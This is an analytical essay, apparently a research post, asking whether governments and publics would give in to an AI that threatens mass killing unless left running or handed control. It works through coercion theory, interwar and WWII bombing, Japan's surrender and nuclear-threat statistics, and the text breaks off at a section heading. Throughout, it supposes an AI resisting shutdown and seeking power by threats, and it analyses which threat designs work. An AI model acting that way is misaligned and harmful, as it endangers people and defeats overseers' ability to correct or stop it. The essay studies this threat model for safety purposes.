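# Would governments and publics give in to an AI's threat of mass harm? The record of no-concessions policies, bombing and public resolve

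## Threats, demands and the refusal to concede

An AI system might threaten to kill many people unless governments leave it running or hand it control. Whether governments would comply affects how much power an AI would need to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world. If they would give in, an AI able to kill many people could gain that advantage without being able to defeat an army. Otherwise, it would have to overpower governments.

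No AI has carried out a threat of mass harm, so any forecast relies on how governments and publics have responded to people who threatened them with bombers, nuclear weapons, hijacked aircraft or ransom notes. Political scientists call this subject coercion, the use of threats to make someone do what the threatener wants.

### Brute force and the power to hurt

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling separated brute force from what he called the power to hurt. A strong enough army can take a city whatever the inhabitants want. Hurting the inhabitants gains nothing directly, and works only if they change their behaviour to avoid further harm.

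An attacker who relies on force needs more of it than the defender has, but the defender's strength does not cancel the attacker's ability to cause pain. Schelling wrote that nobody in the 1960s believed the Soviet Union could take New York or Chicago, though they didn't doubt that it might destroy people and buildings there. Force also achieves only what doesn't require the victim's cooperation. A policeman can knock a man out, but to walk him to jail he uses a hold that hurts until the man moves his own legs. An AI that wanted people to staff power stations or sign laws would likewise have to make them cooperate, at least until it had machines for the work.

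In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers only AI systems of roughly human-level power, which could mount cyberattacks or acts of chemical and biological terrorism. Far weaker systems would pose little risk, and far stronger ones would have no more reason to bargain with humans than a person who steps on an anthill has to bargain with the ants. The question of whether governments would yield arises only in the wide range between these extremes.

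### Deterrence and compellence

Threats also differ in purpose. Deterrence uses a threat to keep someone from acting. In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, Schelling proposed the word "compellence" for using a threat to make someone do something or stop doing it. He explained the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across the road only has to sit there, and the other driver decides whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car to move has a harder job, because he must go so fast that he can no longer stop, while leaving the other driver just enough time to move.

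A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, whereas a compellent one needs a deadline, and a badly chosen deadline makes compliance either impossible or unnecessary. Deterrent demands are also clearer. "'Leave me alone' is simple; 'Cooperate' is inexact and open-ended," Schelling wrote. A demand that governments leave an AI running is simple in this sense, because officials would know what act would break the bargain, and each day without incident would confirm that they had understood it. A demand for control would leave open what the AI would control, how much of it, and for how long. But Schelling noticed that deterring an opponent from continuing something already under way has much of the character of compellence, so an AI that made its threat after engineers had begun to shut it down would have lost part of the deterrer's advantage.

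Threatening one enormous blow is a poor way to make someone act. Schelling argued that if somebody holds up a large bomb and promises to throw it unless another person moves, the threat is not believable until he throws it, and by then the damage is done. People trying to compel others therefore tend to start with pressure that they can keep up and then stop once the other side complies. In June 1945, French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and warned that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman got them to leave without force by telling de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew.

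Small steps can also get around a commitment to refuse. Schelling's example is a child who has been told not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Similarly, a government that would never capitulate, in the sense of granting the main demand under threat, may still make a series of partial concessions that add up to the same thing.

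### Why a threat also needs a promise

A threat is credible if the target thinks the harm will probably follow a refusal. The coercer also needs to offer assurance, which is a reason for the target to believe that the harm will not follow if it complies. "One more step and I shoot" stops a man only if he also understands that he will be safe standing still. Schelling admitted in a footnote that he had sometimes tried vague threats of anger on one of his children, and that another had pointed out that "Daddy's mad already," which meant that obeying could not prevent the anger.

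The political scientist Reid Pauly argues in *The Art of Coercion* (2025) that strong states coerce badly largely because they fail to assure targets that compliance will spare them. The estimates he collects put the success rate of American threats at 18, 29 or 31 percent, depending on how one counts. He describes an "assurance dilemma": steps that make a threat more believable make the promise of restraint less believable. A coercer who destroys his means of punishment proves that he will not use it, but he can no longer threaten anyone with it. Targets may also doubt the promise because one punishment backs several demands, because other coercers remain unsatisfied, or because a concession may reveal something that prompts another threat.

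Assurance failed in Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq destroyed its weapons of mass destruction programme and admitted inspectors, though it never disclosed everything, and its leaders concluded that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and he chose defiance. Muammar Qaddafi, by contrast, gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003. But by Pauly's account, the invasion of Iraq and the capture of Saddam led him to demand assurances rather than surrender, and the United States and Britain had to work hard to persuade him that he would not be next. Their air forces helped to topple him eight years later.

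All of Pauly's main cases concern nuclear programmes, and none involves an imminent threat of mass death. He also accepts that assurance need not be perfect, since people will concede at worse odds of being spared when the threatened punishment is worse. In 2003 Iran scaled back its weapons work under severe military threat although nobody had tried to reassure it, but it continued activities that it could more easily deny. This case suggests that even a distrusted AI might win some concessions.

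Matthew Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), tested the point on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imagined 2025 crisis in which China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over islands that Japan administers. The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed for more. A record of restraint made people about 13 percent less willing to resist. Chinese superiority made China's threat more believable and its promise of restraint less believable, but the second effect was about half the size of the first, so on balance power still helped the coercer. The effects were modest, and the record of restraint alone accounted for under 2 percent of the variation in answers. China also threatened only provocations against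 American forces, which are far less severe than mass killing.

An AI would have trouble on both counts. Goldstein argues that its capabilities would be hard to measure and that, because they would keep growing, either side could expect the terms of a bargain to change later.

### When giving in is the smaller loss

None of these authors puts the target's choice in the following form, which is a homemade device for comparing one case with another. Let *p* be the chance of the harm after a refusal and *q* its chance after compliance. *H* is the size of the harm, *C* the cost of the demand itself, and *F* the cost of the further demands that compliance invites. A government that refuses expects to lose *p* × *H*. One that complies expects to lose *q* × *H*, plus *C*, plus *F*. Giving in is therefore the smaller loss when

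(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C* + *F*.

If a government thinks a threat to kill 10,000 people has an even chance of being real, *p* is 0.5. The chance that the killing happens even if the government complies is *q*. If the government trusts the threatener fairly well and sets *q* at 0.1, complying saves 4,000 lives on average. If it barely trusts the threatener and sets *q* at 0.4, complying saves 1,000. Lower trust cuts the expected benefit of complying by three quarters, even though the threat is just as credible.

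The right-hand side has to be in the same unit, as the number of lives whose loss the government would consider equally bad. Hold the demand itself at 500 and let only the expected further demands grow:

| *C* + *F* | *q* = 0.1 (compliance saves 4,000) | *q* = 0.4 (compliance saves 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 + 0 = 500 | give in | give in |
| 500 + 1,500 = 2,000 | give in | refuse |
| 500 + 4,500 = 5,000 | refuse | refuse |

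In the middle row, whether the government concedes depends on how much it trusts the threatener, and its choice changes when *q* passes 0.3. In the bottom row, the government refuses even a fairly trustworthy threatener because it expects him to threaten it again.

The arithmetic is easy, but frightened officials would have to guess every input before a deadline, and many people would refuse to say how many lives self-government is worth. A larger *H* favours giving in, but a demand for control of the state also raises *C*, perhaps beyond any figure. Pauly makes the related point that demands for regime change leave no room for a bargain, since targets "do not commit suicide for fear of death."

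Scholars disagree most about *F*. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, describe "Ethelred's trap", named after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders with cash. Paying strengthens the threatener and so creates a bigger threat, which may make fighting the better choice. Handing an AI computing power or infrastructure would strengthen it in the same way. In theory, though, a government may do better with a series of short deals than with a war if power grows smoothly with wealth and the threatener can keep at least its short-term promises.

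Todd Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that a state that appeases one aggressor gains a reputation for being soft, and that a strong coercer has to make up for this with smaller demands or side payments. In a later study of more than 200 coercive threats, *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, Sechser (2018) found support for the idea that states give in more readily when they expect no further challenges. Cebul and colleagues think a target may refuse for a simpler reason, which is that it expects intolerable demands whatever it does and so has nothing to gain by yielding. In the inequality, this is a high *q* rather than a high *F*. The difference matters because a side payment can offset a loss of reputation but does little for a target that expects to suffer anyway.

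Treisman (2004) disputes the assumption that refusal protects a state against later challengers. Fighting uses up resources, so a state with many potential enemies may deter the others better if it buys off one of them. His argument is strongest for an overstretched government facing several limited threats, and weaker when the first challenger demands the resources the government needs to deter the others.

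### Feelings, votes and decisions

The inequality treats a country as a single decision-maker, but morale, resolve, votes and government action can differ. Morale is how people feel under attack and whether they keep working and obeying. Resolve is the willingness to endure harm and loss rather than concede, and it can survive low morale. A frightened voter may still back the candidate who promises to refuse. Governments sometimes act in secret, and often before anyone has a chance to vote.

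Coercers have long expected that making civilians suffer will make their leaders surrender. When American forces shelled Vera Cruz in 1847, foreign consuls asked General Scott for a truce so that women, children and neutrals could leave. He refused, expecting pressure from inside the city to hasten its surrender. Schelling uses the bombing of London in 1940 as an example of this strategy failing. Churchill worried that Londoners might panic, and for them the bombs were pure violence. For the government, the bombs caused inefficiency by disrupting transport and keeping people from work, and it was not going to change its policy for fear of a few casualties. The people being bombed suffer *H* themselves, while *F* falls largely on people who will face the next demand.

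Opinion surveys measure something different from all of these. Cebul and colleagues asked respondents to answer as policy advisers, and the respondents faced no consequences for their advice. Cebul and colleagues cite research in which elites were more patient than ordinary citizens and better at thinking through an opponent's next move, but they expect officials to react to threats and promises in the same direction as the public, though perhaps not to the same degree.

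A government with a no-concessions policy announces in advance that it will not grant the demands of hostage-takers or extortionists, as the United States does for groups that seize its citizens. It hopes that a reputation for refusing will reduce the number of future threats. Game theorists have modelled when such a rule benefits a government and when the government will abandon it. The policy is difficult because a refusal may kill people who are in danger now, while the people it may protect are unknown and in the future. Sechser's finding about expected challenges applies here too, because a government that foresees no later threat has no use for the reputation and may as well concede.

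## 1921 to 1945: City bombing and the expected collapse of civilian morale

Between the world wars, many European ministers and officers believed that an enemy could win by bombing civilians until they demanded peace. Nobody had tried it on a large scale, so they had to guess how people would respond. The British recorded their guesses in detail, and historians have since compared them with what happened after 1940.

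### Douhet's argument

Giulio Douhet, an Italian artillery officer who had commanded one of the first army air units, proposed during the First World War that Italy send 500 bombers against Austrian cities. His superiors refused, and a court martial imprisoned him for criticising them. He published his theory in 1921 in a book translated into English as *The Command of the Air* (1942).

Air Force Magazine's *Apocalypse Then* (2013) includes extracts from Douhet, who argued that aircraft had abolished the front line. Armies used to shield the people behind them, but bombers could fly over any fortification, so every citizen would become a combatant. He thought no defence could stop aircraft because they were fast and the sky was vast. An air force should therefore destroy the enemy's aircraft on the ground and then attack its cities, using explosives to break buildings, incendiaries to burn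 them, and gas to keep the firemen away. He reckoned that 20 tons of bombs could do this to a city centre within a radius of about 250 metres. He expected news of one ruined city to terrify people in the next. Workers would abandon a factory after losing a single machine shop, officials would be unable to keep order, and eventually the people would "rise up and demand an end to the war." Douhet considered this merciful because it would be quick.

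Richard Kohn and Joseph Harahan, who edited a 1983 reprint of Douhet's book, noted that he vastly overestimated the damage done by a ton of bombs and underestimated air defence. The last step of his argument, that frightened civilians would force their government to end the war, is also doubtful. They would have to turn against their own government rather than the bombers, and be able to influence it. The political scientist Robert Pape later called this kind of coercion punishment, and distinguished it from denial, which removes the target's military means of getting its way.

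### What the British expected

Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister who was then a senior minister, told the House of Commons on 10 November 1932 that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombing, because "the bomber will always get through." He said the only defence was to kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy. Two years later Winston Churchill predicted that continuous attack would drive three or four million Londoners into the open country.

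Richard Titmuss traced the government's forecasts in two chapters of his official history of Britain's wartime social services (1950), *The Expected Attack* and *The Expected Consequences*. Officials multiplied the tonnage an enemy might drop by the casualties each ton might cause. In 1924 the Air Staff expected 100 tons on London on the first day. By 1939 planners were allowing for up to 3,500 tons on the first day and an average of 700 tons a day for a fortnight.

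Officials assumed that each ton of bombs would cause fifty casualties. The figure came from sixteen German night raids on London in 1917 and 1918, which killed 270 people and injured 818. Two of the raids caused more than forty percent of these casualties, and the total included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 killed or injured in a rush for a shelter. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure came from. In 1938 the Air Raid Precautions Department raised it to 72, based on a few raids on Barcelona. About six months later the Home Office received figures for almost all the bombing of Barcelona, which gave 17 casualties per ton, but Titmuss could not tell whether anyone had used them.

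In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated war planning, assumed a sixty-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need 1 million to 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office expected to bury people in mass graves, because coffins would have taken 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 local authorities received a million burial forms.

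Officials worried about panic at least as much. In 1931 planners considered a police cordon around London to stop people fleeing. Before the Munich crisis the police commissioner asked for some 17,000 regular soldiers, as well as 20,000 reserve constables, to control the exodus. In October 1938 eighteen psychiatrists and other mental health experts warned the Ministry of Health that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's own estimates, that would mean three or four million cases of panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in six months. Titmuss searched thousands of official papers and found almost no sign that these fears rested on more than instinct. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona told the ministry that hysteria and severe anxiety had been very rare there during the civil war.

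These forecasts affected policy before any bombs fell. Churchill later wrote that ministers had to imagine frightful scenes of ruin in London if they quarrelled with Hitler. In the autumn of 1938, the authorities issued 38 million gas masks (Jones 2016, *Air raids and the crowd*) while Britain and France pressed Czechoslovakia to hand its border regions to Germany. Britain was also unready for war and much of the public dreaded another one, so historians disagree about how much the fear of bombing contributed to this policy. But the government had greatly overestimated the harm, *H* in the inequality above, which made the case for giving in look stronger than it was.

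### Prague, Copenhagen and Rotterdam

Germany obtained three surrenders in fourteen months with the help of a threat to bomb a city.

President Emil Hácha of Czechoslovakia went to Berlin on 14 March 1939, after Slovakia had broken away under German pressure. Hitler received him after one the next morning and told him the German army would march in at six. Hermann Göring, who commanded the air force, said he would be sorry to have to bomb Prague. Hácha collapsed, and Hitler's doctor revived him with an injection. Hácha told Prague not to resist, and shortly before four he signed a paper placing his people in Hitler's hands. At Nuremberg in 1946, Göring testified that he had mentioned bombing as an argument that might speed things up.

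Hácha had almost no hope of defending the country. The Munich agreement had taken its border fortifications, German territory surrounded the Czech lands on three sides, and nobody was coming to help. Germany demanded the whole state in return for a promise of autonomy that it later made meaningless, though Hácha kept the title of president until 1945. Pauly's point that demands for regime change leave no room for a bargain therefore needs a qualification. A government that expects to lose the state whether or not it fights loses little more by accepting the demand than by refusing, and it may give way to save the capital.

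Before dawn on 9 April 1940, the German envoy gave Denmark an ultimatum as troops crossed the border and landed in Copenhagen harbour. The government had about two hours to decide. Bombers flew low over the city and dropped leaflets. The army had about 14,500 men, many of them recent conscripts, to defend a small, flat country. General William Prior wanted to go on fighting, but King Christian X and the cabinet stopped the resistance after sixteen Danish soldiers had died. Germany demanded military occupation but promised to respect Denmark's independence and territory. The king, the parliament and the courts stayed in place, and Denmark even held a free election in March 1943. That August, Germany demanded that the government declare a state of emergency and impose the death penalty for sabotage. The cabinet refused and resigned. Denmark was no better able to resist by force than in 1940,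 but Germany was demanding more and was now losing the war.

Norway received a very similar ultimatum on the same morning and rejected it. It had mountains, distance from Germany and a prospect of British help. When King Haakon refused the next day to appoint the fascist Vidkun Quisling as prime minister, German aircraft bombed the villages where the king and his ministers had taken refuge. They held out for two months and then continued the war from London.

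The Dutch surrender is the case in which bombing itself deserves the most credit. By 14 May 1940, the fifth day of the invasion, the Germans had broken the main defensive line and held the southern bank of the river at Rotterdam. Queen Wilhelmina and her cabinet had left for London, having authorised General Henri Winkelman to surrender when he thought further resistance pointless. He was still fighting that afternoon when, during negotiations for the surrender of Rotterdam, German bombers destroyed the city centre, killing between 800 and 900 people and leaving about 80,000 homeless. The Germans then threatened to do the same to Utrecht, and Winkelman ordered his army to surrender that evening. He gave up a campaign he would almost certainly have lost within days. The government in London kept the navy, most of the merchant fleet and the colonies, and stayed in the war.

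In all three places the Germans could have taken the city by force if their threat had failed. Threatening to bomb saved them time and casualties, but none of these cases shows that the threat would have worked without an army close behind.

### The Blitz

Britain in 1940 had the Channel, a navy, a fighter force that had just survived the summer, and hope of American supplies. Between September 1940 and May 1941 German bombers killed more than 40,000 British civilians. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss put the civilian dead for the whole war in Great Britain at 62,464, about half of them Londoners. The enemy had been killing British civilians for over three years before it had killed more soldiers than women and children.

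The forecasts had been wrong by a factor of ten or more. By Titmuss's provisional figures, piloted aircraft dropped fewer tons of bombs on London in the entire war than the roughly 10,000 that planners had expected in the first fortnight. Each ton caused between fifteen and twenty casualties in the large cities, not the fifty to seventy-two forecast. Yet officials had given little thought to damage to housing. A ton of explosive on a built-up area destroyed about ten houses and made another twenty-five temporarily uninhabitable, and by June 1941 about 2.25 million people had lost their homes for at least a time.

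The bombing did frighten people. Observers from Mass-Observation, a research organisation that recorded everyday behaviour, reached Coventry the day after the raid of 14 November 1940, which killed more than 500 people. They described women screaming, trembling and fainting in the street, and reported more open hysteria and terror in one evening than they had seen in the previous two months across all the areas they had covered. The dominant feeling was helplessness. But the factories were working again within weeks, and no movement for peace followed. Tom Harrisson, one of the organisation's founders, warned in *Living Through the Blitz* (1976) that survivors' later memories left out much of the fear they had felt.

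People's behaviour is easier to measure than their feelings. In *Argument of Strain*, Titmuss reported that hospitals and clinics saw no increase in neurotic patients during the raids. The suicide rate among women in 1941 was a fifth below its pre-war average, and convictions for drunkenness fell by more than half over the war. Thousands of people in Plymouth, Hull and Merseyside walked out of their cities every evening to sleep in the country. Ministers took this "trekking" as a sign that morale was failing, but investigators found that trekkers whose homes had escaped serious damage missed no more work than people who slept at home. Workers whose houses became permanently uninhabitable lost about six days of work on average. At the peak, only about one person in seven in central London spent the night in a Tube station or public shelter.

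More people left Greater London in the weeks around the outbreak of war, when they were expecting bombs (about 1.44 million by the end of September 1939), than during nine months of bombing (914,000 between mid-1940 and mid-1941). The comparison isn't perfect, because some of the most fearful had already gone when the bombing began. Titmuss suggested that imagining the attack may have been worse than living through it, since action and company relieved the tension. He also thought it mattered that evacuation stayed voluntary, so people knew they could leave if the strain became unbearable.

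Jones, Woolven and colleagues (2004), in *Civilian morale during the second world war*, re-examined wartime medical literature and assessments. They also found little evidence that admissions for mental illness had risen much, but treated the statistic with caution because civilians had little to gain from going to hospital, whereas a diagnosis could take a soldier out of the front line. Some distress may have appeared instead as physical complaints without a clear physical cause, such as indigestion or breathlessness. Titmuss had mentioned a finding that perforated ulcers became more common as more bombs fell. Jones and colleagues still concluded that planners had underestimated how adaptable people were and how much it helped to give them a role in their own defence. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, other historians maintain that there was widespread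 fear, breakdowns and mass panic.

The Blitz tested resolve against a limited danger. Around 30,000 Londoners died from enemy action in the whole war, roughly one in 300 of the pre-war population. *Public Panic and Morale*, a later paper by Jones and others, attributes part of the resilience to German bombers' inability to concentrate their attack over a wide area, which meant that most civilians could expect to live. Titmuss similarly wrote that if the attack had come as early and been as devastating as the planners feared, events might not have refuted their anxiety about morale so emphatically.

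### From Hull and Birmingham to the bombing of German homes

In 1941 the British government commissioned a study of two bombed cities, Hull and Birmingham, partly to learn what its own bombers might achieve. Researchers led by the scientists Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal measured housing damage, lost production and casualties, and collected accounts of how people had behaved. In April 1942 they reported that the raids had caused alarm but no mass antisocial behaviour. They found no evidence of panic in either city and no measurable effect on health, and they described the nightly trekking out of Hull as a considered response.

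Churchill's scientific adviser Frederick Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, drew on the research a few days before the final report. In a minute of 30 March 1942, he wrote that people seemed to mind losing their house more than losing friends or relatives, and that Hull had shown signs of strain although only a tenth of its houses had been demolished. He estimated that one ton of bombs would demolish 20 to 40 dwellings and turn out 100 to 200 people, and that a bomber would drop about 40 tons in its lifetime. If 10,000 bombers dropped half their loads on the built-up areas of Germany's 58 largest towns, most of the inhabitants, about 22 million people, would lose their homes. He concluded that there was little doubt this "would break the spirit of the people."

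Cherwell's multiplication is correct, since 200,000 tons at 100 to 200 people made homeless per ton gives 20 to 40 million, but his inputs were less reliable. By Titmuss's later count for London, a ton destroyed about ten houses, rather than 20 to 40, and left 35 people permanently homeless and 80 temporarily so. The scientists Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett objected that Cherwell's estimate of the destruction was five or six times too high. Neither his figures nor theirs addressed whether people who lost their homes would stop working or demand peace. Cherwell had evidence that losing a home upset people, but the researchers had found no sign that upset people did either. The Air Ministry had already told Bomber Command in February to aim at the morale of civilians, especially industrial workers, so the minute gave a justification for an existing policy.

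### Germany under the bombs

Allied bombing killed some 360,000 Germans. The Hamburg raids of July 1943 alone killed about 40,000 people and destroyed more than 300,000 homes. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, thought that six more attacks like these would stop German arms production. But Hamburg lost the equivalent of only 1.8 months of output, and German production of aircraft, tanks and guns peaked in the second half of 1944.

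Between March and July 1945, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey interviewed over 3,700 people about their morale in 34 German towns, seven of which had never been bombed. The interviewers asked many people about their lives in wartime before mentioning air raids. The analysts also read captured letters and German secret police reports. *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) reported that defeatism, fear, distrust of leaders and willingness to surrender were all more common in bombed towns than in unbombed ones. By early 1944 about three quarters of Germans thought the war was lost. The survey's summary report concluded that Germans would have voted to leave the war well before it ended if they could have.

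The people interviewed had just been defeated and were talking to representatives of the occupying army, who would probably have liked to hear that Germans had wanted to stop. This would inflate the overall share who claimed to have given up, but it is less likely to explain the difference between towns.

As bombing grew heavier, it had less additional effect on morale. Morale was no worse in the most heavily bombed towns than in towns that had been bombed much less, and people there showed more apathy than anger. According to the analysts, lighter raids spread over many places would have lowered morale more than repeated heavy raids on a few. People also kept working as long as they had the means. The survey attributed this largely to the police state, which arrested about one in every thousand Germans for a political offence in 1944.

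Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2020), in *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance*, tested whether bombing led people to act against the Nazi regime. They collected records of nearly 2,000 people tried in 1943 and 1944 before the People's Court, which dealt with treason, and noted when and where each act of resistance began. The charges ranged from defeatist remarks and leaflets to the plot to kill Hitler in July 1944. Simply comparing bombed and unbombed towns would be misleading, because the Allies picked industrial cities, where opposition was probably stronger anyway.

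The researchers avoided this problem in two ways. First, they compared towns on either side of the range limit of fully loaded American B-17 bombers, about 985 kilometres from their bases in eastern England. Towns just inside the limit received more bombs than otherwise similar towns just outside it, and the comparison suggested that doubling the tonnage led to about 12 percent more new cases of resistance. Second, they followed the same towns over time and used changes in the wind. Strong winds shortened the bombers' range and diverted them to nearer targets, so the weather partly determined which towns were bombed in a given month. With this method, they found that doubling the tonnage raised the number of new cases by 4.8 percent.

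A simpler comparison of the same towns over time, which did not use wind data, gave a slightly negative result that could have been chance. Adena and colleagues explain that the Allies bombed strategically important cities first, when they had fewer bombs to drop. The positive effect therefore depends on their assumption that range and wind influenced resistance only through bombing. Its size also depends on the method, since an earlier summary they wrote for the policy site VoxEU gave the top of the range as 19 percent. As far as the researchers could tell, the effect did not come from the secret police making more arrests after raids. But the court tried few people in a country of about 80 million, so an increase of 5 or 12 percent would not threaten any government.

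Bombing increased resistance more where Germans could hear the BBC, although the regime punished listening with prison. Doubling the tonnage increased resistance by 8.3 percent in places with the best reception and by almost nothing in those with the worst. Radio alone had only a small effect. The researchers think the two worked together because the BBC reported the war fairly honestly, including British defeats, and the bombers overhead confirmed that Germany was losing.

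They also examined 352 of Germany's most successful fighter pilots, who shot down an average of 1.94 Allied aircraft a month. After the first raid on a pilot's home town, his monthly tally fell by about 0.4 to 0.6. His risk of death, capture or disabling injury fell too, which suggests that he was taking fewer chances. So bombing could sap the will of people who weren't under the bombs, as Douhet had argued, but it did not cause the revolt he expected. Since January 1943 the Allies had demanded unconditional surrender, so Germans who wanted to overthrow Hitler could not be sure what they would gain by doing so.

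### Japan's surrender

On the night of 9 March 1945 American bombers burned a large part of Tokyo and killed at least 80,000 people. By August they had burned more than sixty Japanese cities. The Strategic Bombing Survey interviewed about 3,000 Japanese civilians at the end of the year and published the results in its *Summary Report* on the Pacific War (1946). Only 2 percent said that in June 1944 they had expected defeat. The figure rose to 19 percent for March 1945, 46 percent for June and 68 percent for just before the surrender. Sixty-four percent of all interviewees said they had reached a point where they personally felt unable to go on. More than half of those who had come to expect defeat gave air attacks other than the atomic bombs as the main reason.

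Japan's leaders did not consult the public about surrender. Six men decided on war and peace, and they needed to agree: the prime minister, the foreign minister, and the ministers and chiefs of staff of the army and navy. They met on 9 August, after an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima and hours after the Soviet Union had invaded Manchuria. During the day they learned that a second bomb had hit Nagasaki, but they still split three against three. Foreign Minister Tōgō's side would accept the Allied terms if the Emperor kept his position. War Minister Anami and the two chiefs of staff also insisted that Japan disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals and avoid occupation, or at least limit it. Anami would not yield, though he believed that the Americans might have a hundred atomic bombs and that Tokyo might be next. He told the cabinet so that day, relying on a captured American pilot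 who knew nothing about the subject. Prime Minister Suzuki broke the deadlock by asking Emperor Hirohito to decide, and early on 10 August Hirohito sided with Tōgō.

Historians still disagree about what moved Hirohito to surrender. Those who credit the atomic bombs point out that on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, he told Tōgō that Japan could not continue the war against such a weapon and should end it quickly. Sadao Asada emphasized this in *The Shock of the Atomic Bomb and Japan's Decision to Surrender* (1998). The army had planned to win better terms by inflicting heavy losses on an American invasion, but a country with atomic bombs might not need to invade. Hirohito's broadcast on 15 August mentioned a "new and most cruel bomb."

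Tsuyoshi Hasegawa's *Racing the Enemy* (2005) gives more weight to the Soviet invasion than to the atomic bombs. The invasion ended Tokyo's hope, held all summer, that Moscow would mediate. The six leaders had not met in the three days between Hiroshima and the Soviet attack, but they met within hours of learning of it. Historians who give more weight to the bombs reply that Tōgō had asked for a meeting on 8 August and that the others had postponed it because a member was unavailable. Hirohito's surrender broadcast on 15 August cited the bomb, while his message to soldiers and sailors on 17 August left it out and cited the Soviet entry. Both messages were written to persuade their audiences, so neither settles what he thought.

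Pape argued in *Why Japan Surrendered* (1993) that Japan's leaders gave up because they could no longer defend the home islands. The blockade had cut off fuel and food, and the quick Soviet advance in Manchuria showed how the army would fare elsewhere. When Hirohito explained his decision to the six leaders, he complained that the army had not finished its beach defences east of Tokyo. The Strategic Bombing Survey judged that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by November, even without atomic bombs, Soviet entry or an invasion. Later critics, including the historian Barton Bernstein, have pointed out that several of the Japanese officials interviewed for the survey gave less definite answers.

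A final group of historians argues that the war might have ended sooner if the Allies had clearly promised to preserve the throne, the one point on which all six men agreed. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had proposed that the Allies promise in July that Japan could keep a constitutional monarchy under the same dynasty, but President Truman and his advisers removed the passage. Richard Frank's *Downfall* (1999) disputes the historians' argument, citing telegrams intercepted that month. Japan's ambassador in Moscow urged his government to accept unconditional surrender with a single exception for the imperial house, and Tōgō, the leading advocate of peace in the government, refused. An assurance about the Emperor was probably necessary, but the telegrams suggest that it would not have been enough before August.

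Fear of the public may also have contributed to Japan's surrender. Navy Minister Yonai told a colleague on 12 August that the atomic bombs and the Soviet entry were, in a sense, gifts from heaven, because Japan could now stop fighting without admitting that conditions at home had forced it to. Leaders could fear what the people might do even though they never consulted them, which is a weaker version of Douhet's last step. However, months of fire raids had not made the leaders accept the Allied terms, and Anami's side held out after both atomic bombs.

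The American reply of 11 August did not promise to keep the Emperor, but it said that his authority would be subject to the Allied commander, which implied that he would still have some. The military chiefs wanted to ask for better terms. On 14 August Hirohito told them that he found the reply acceptable and ordered them to surrender. That night officers seized the palace grounds to stop the broadcast of his recorded announcement, but the revolt collapsed by morning because the senior commanders obeyed Hirohito. The surrender thus required a ruler whom both factions would follow, and the Allies had given him some reason to believe he would keep his throne.

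## 1945 to 1999: Nuclear threats, Vietnam and the statistics of coercion

After Hiroshima, one aircraft could destroy a city. If governments gave in more readily the more harm they feared, states with nuclear weapons should have won more concessions than other states. Political scientists have tried to measure whether they did, but their answers conflict, largely because they counted different things.

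### Nuclear weapons and the success of threats

In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) studied 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which at least one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Several states sometimes made the same demand, so there are 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. A threat counted as a success only if the target did everything the challenger demanded and the challenger did not have to use force.

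Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time and those without them 32 percent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent. Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for conventional strength, past conflict, shows of force and whether the dispute concerned territory or leadership. The estimated chance of success was then 29 percent for a nuclear challenger and 41 percent for a non-nuclear one, a difference that could be due to chance. The result was similar when they used the number of warheads, counted partial compliance as success, or allowed limited force that killed fewer than 100 people on the target's side.

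Another chapter of the book covers 348 territorial disputes. According to Perkovich's (2017) review of the book, *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, nuclear states won concessions in 35 percent of their disputes and other states in 36 percent. Perkovich also notes that the list of nuclear successes has only ten entries, and that three of them are the same event, the withdrawal of Serb heavy guns from around Sarajevo, because the United States, Britain and France each demanded it. Some failures appear more than once for the same reason, but Sechser and Fuhrmann report that keeping one challenger per episode barely changes their findings.

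They explain the result by what coercers demand. Most want land, hostages or a change of policy, and a nuclear attack would destroy the land and kill the hostages. It would also bring sanctions and isolation, and encourage other countries to build their own bombs. A coercer would rarely accept these consequences, because its survival is seldom at stake. Argentina's rulers kept their troops on the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain could have destroyed Buenos Aires. In the first section's inequality, *H* was enormous, but *p* was close to zero.

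Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear threats could work if the challenger lacked conventional forces, had extremely high stakes or would suffer little for using the weapon. They consider these conditions very rare among states. An AI facing shutdown would have no army and its own existence at stake, so their explanation of when nuclear threats work is a better guide to its threats than their average result for states.

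### Why other researchers found the opposite

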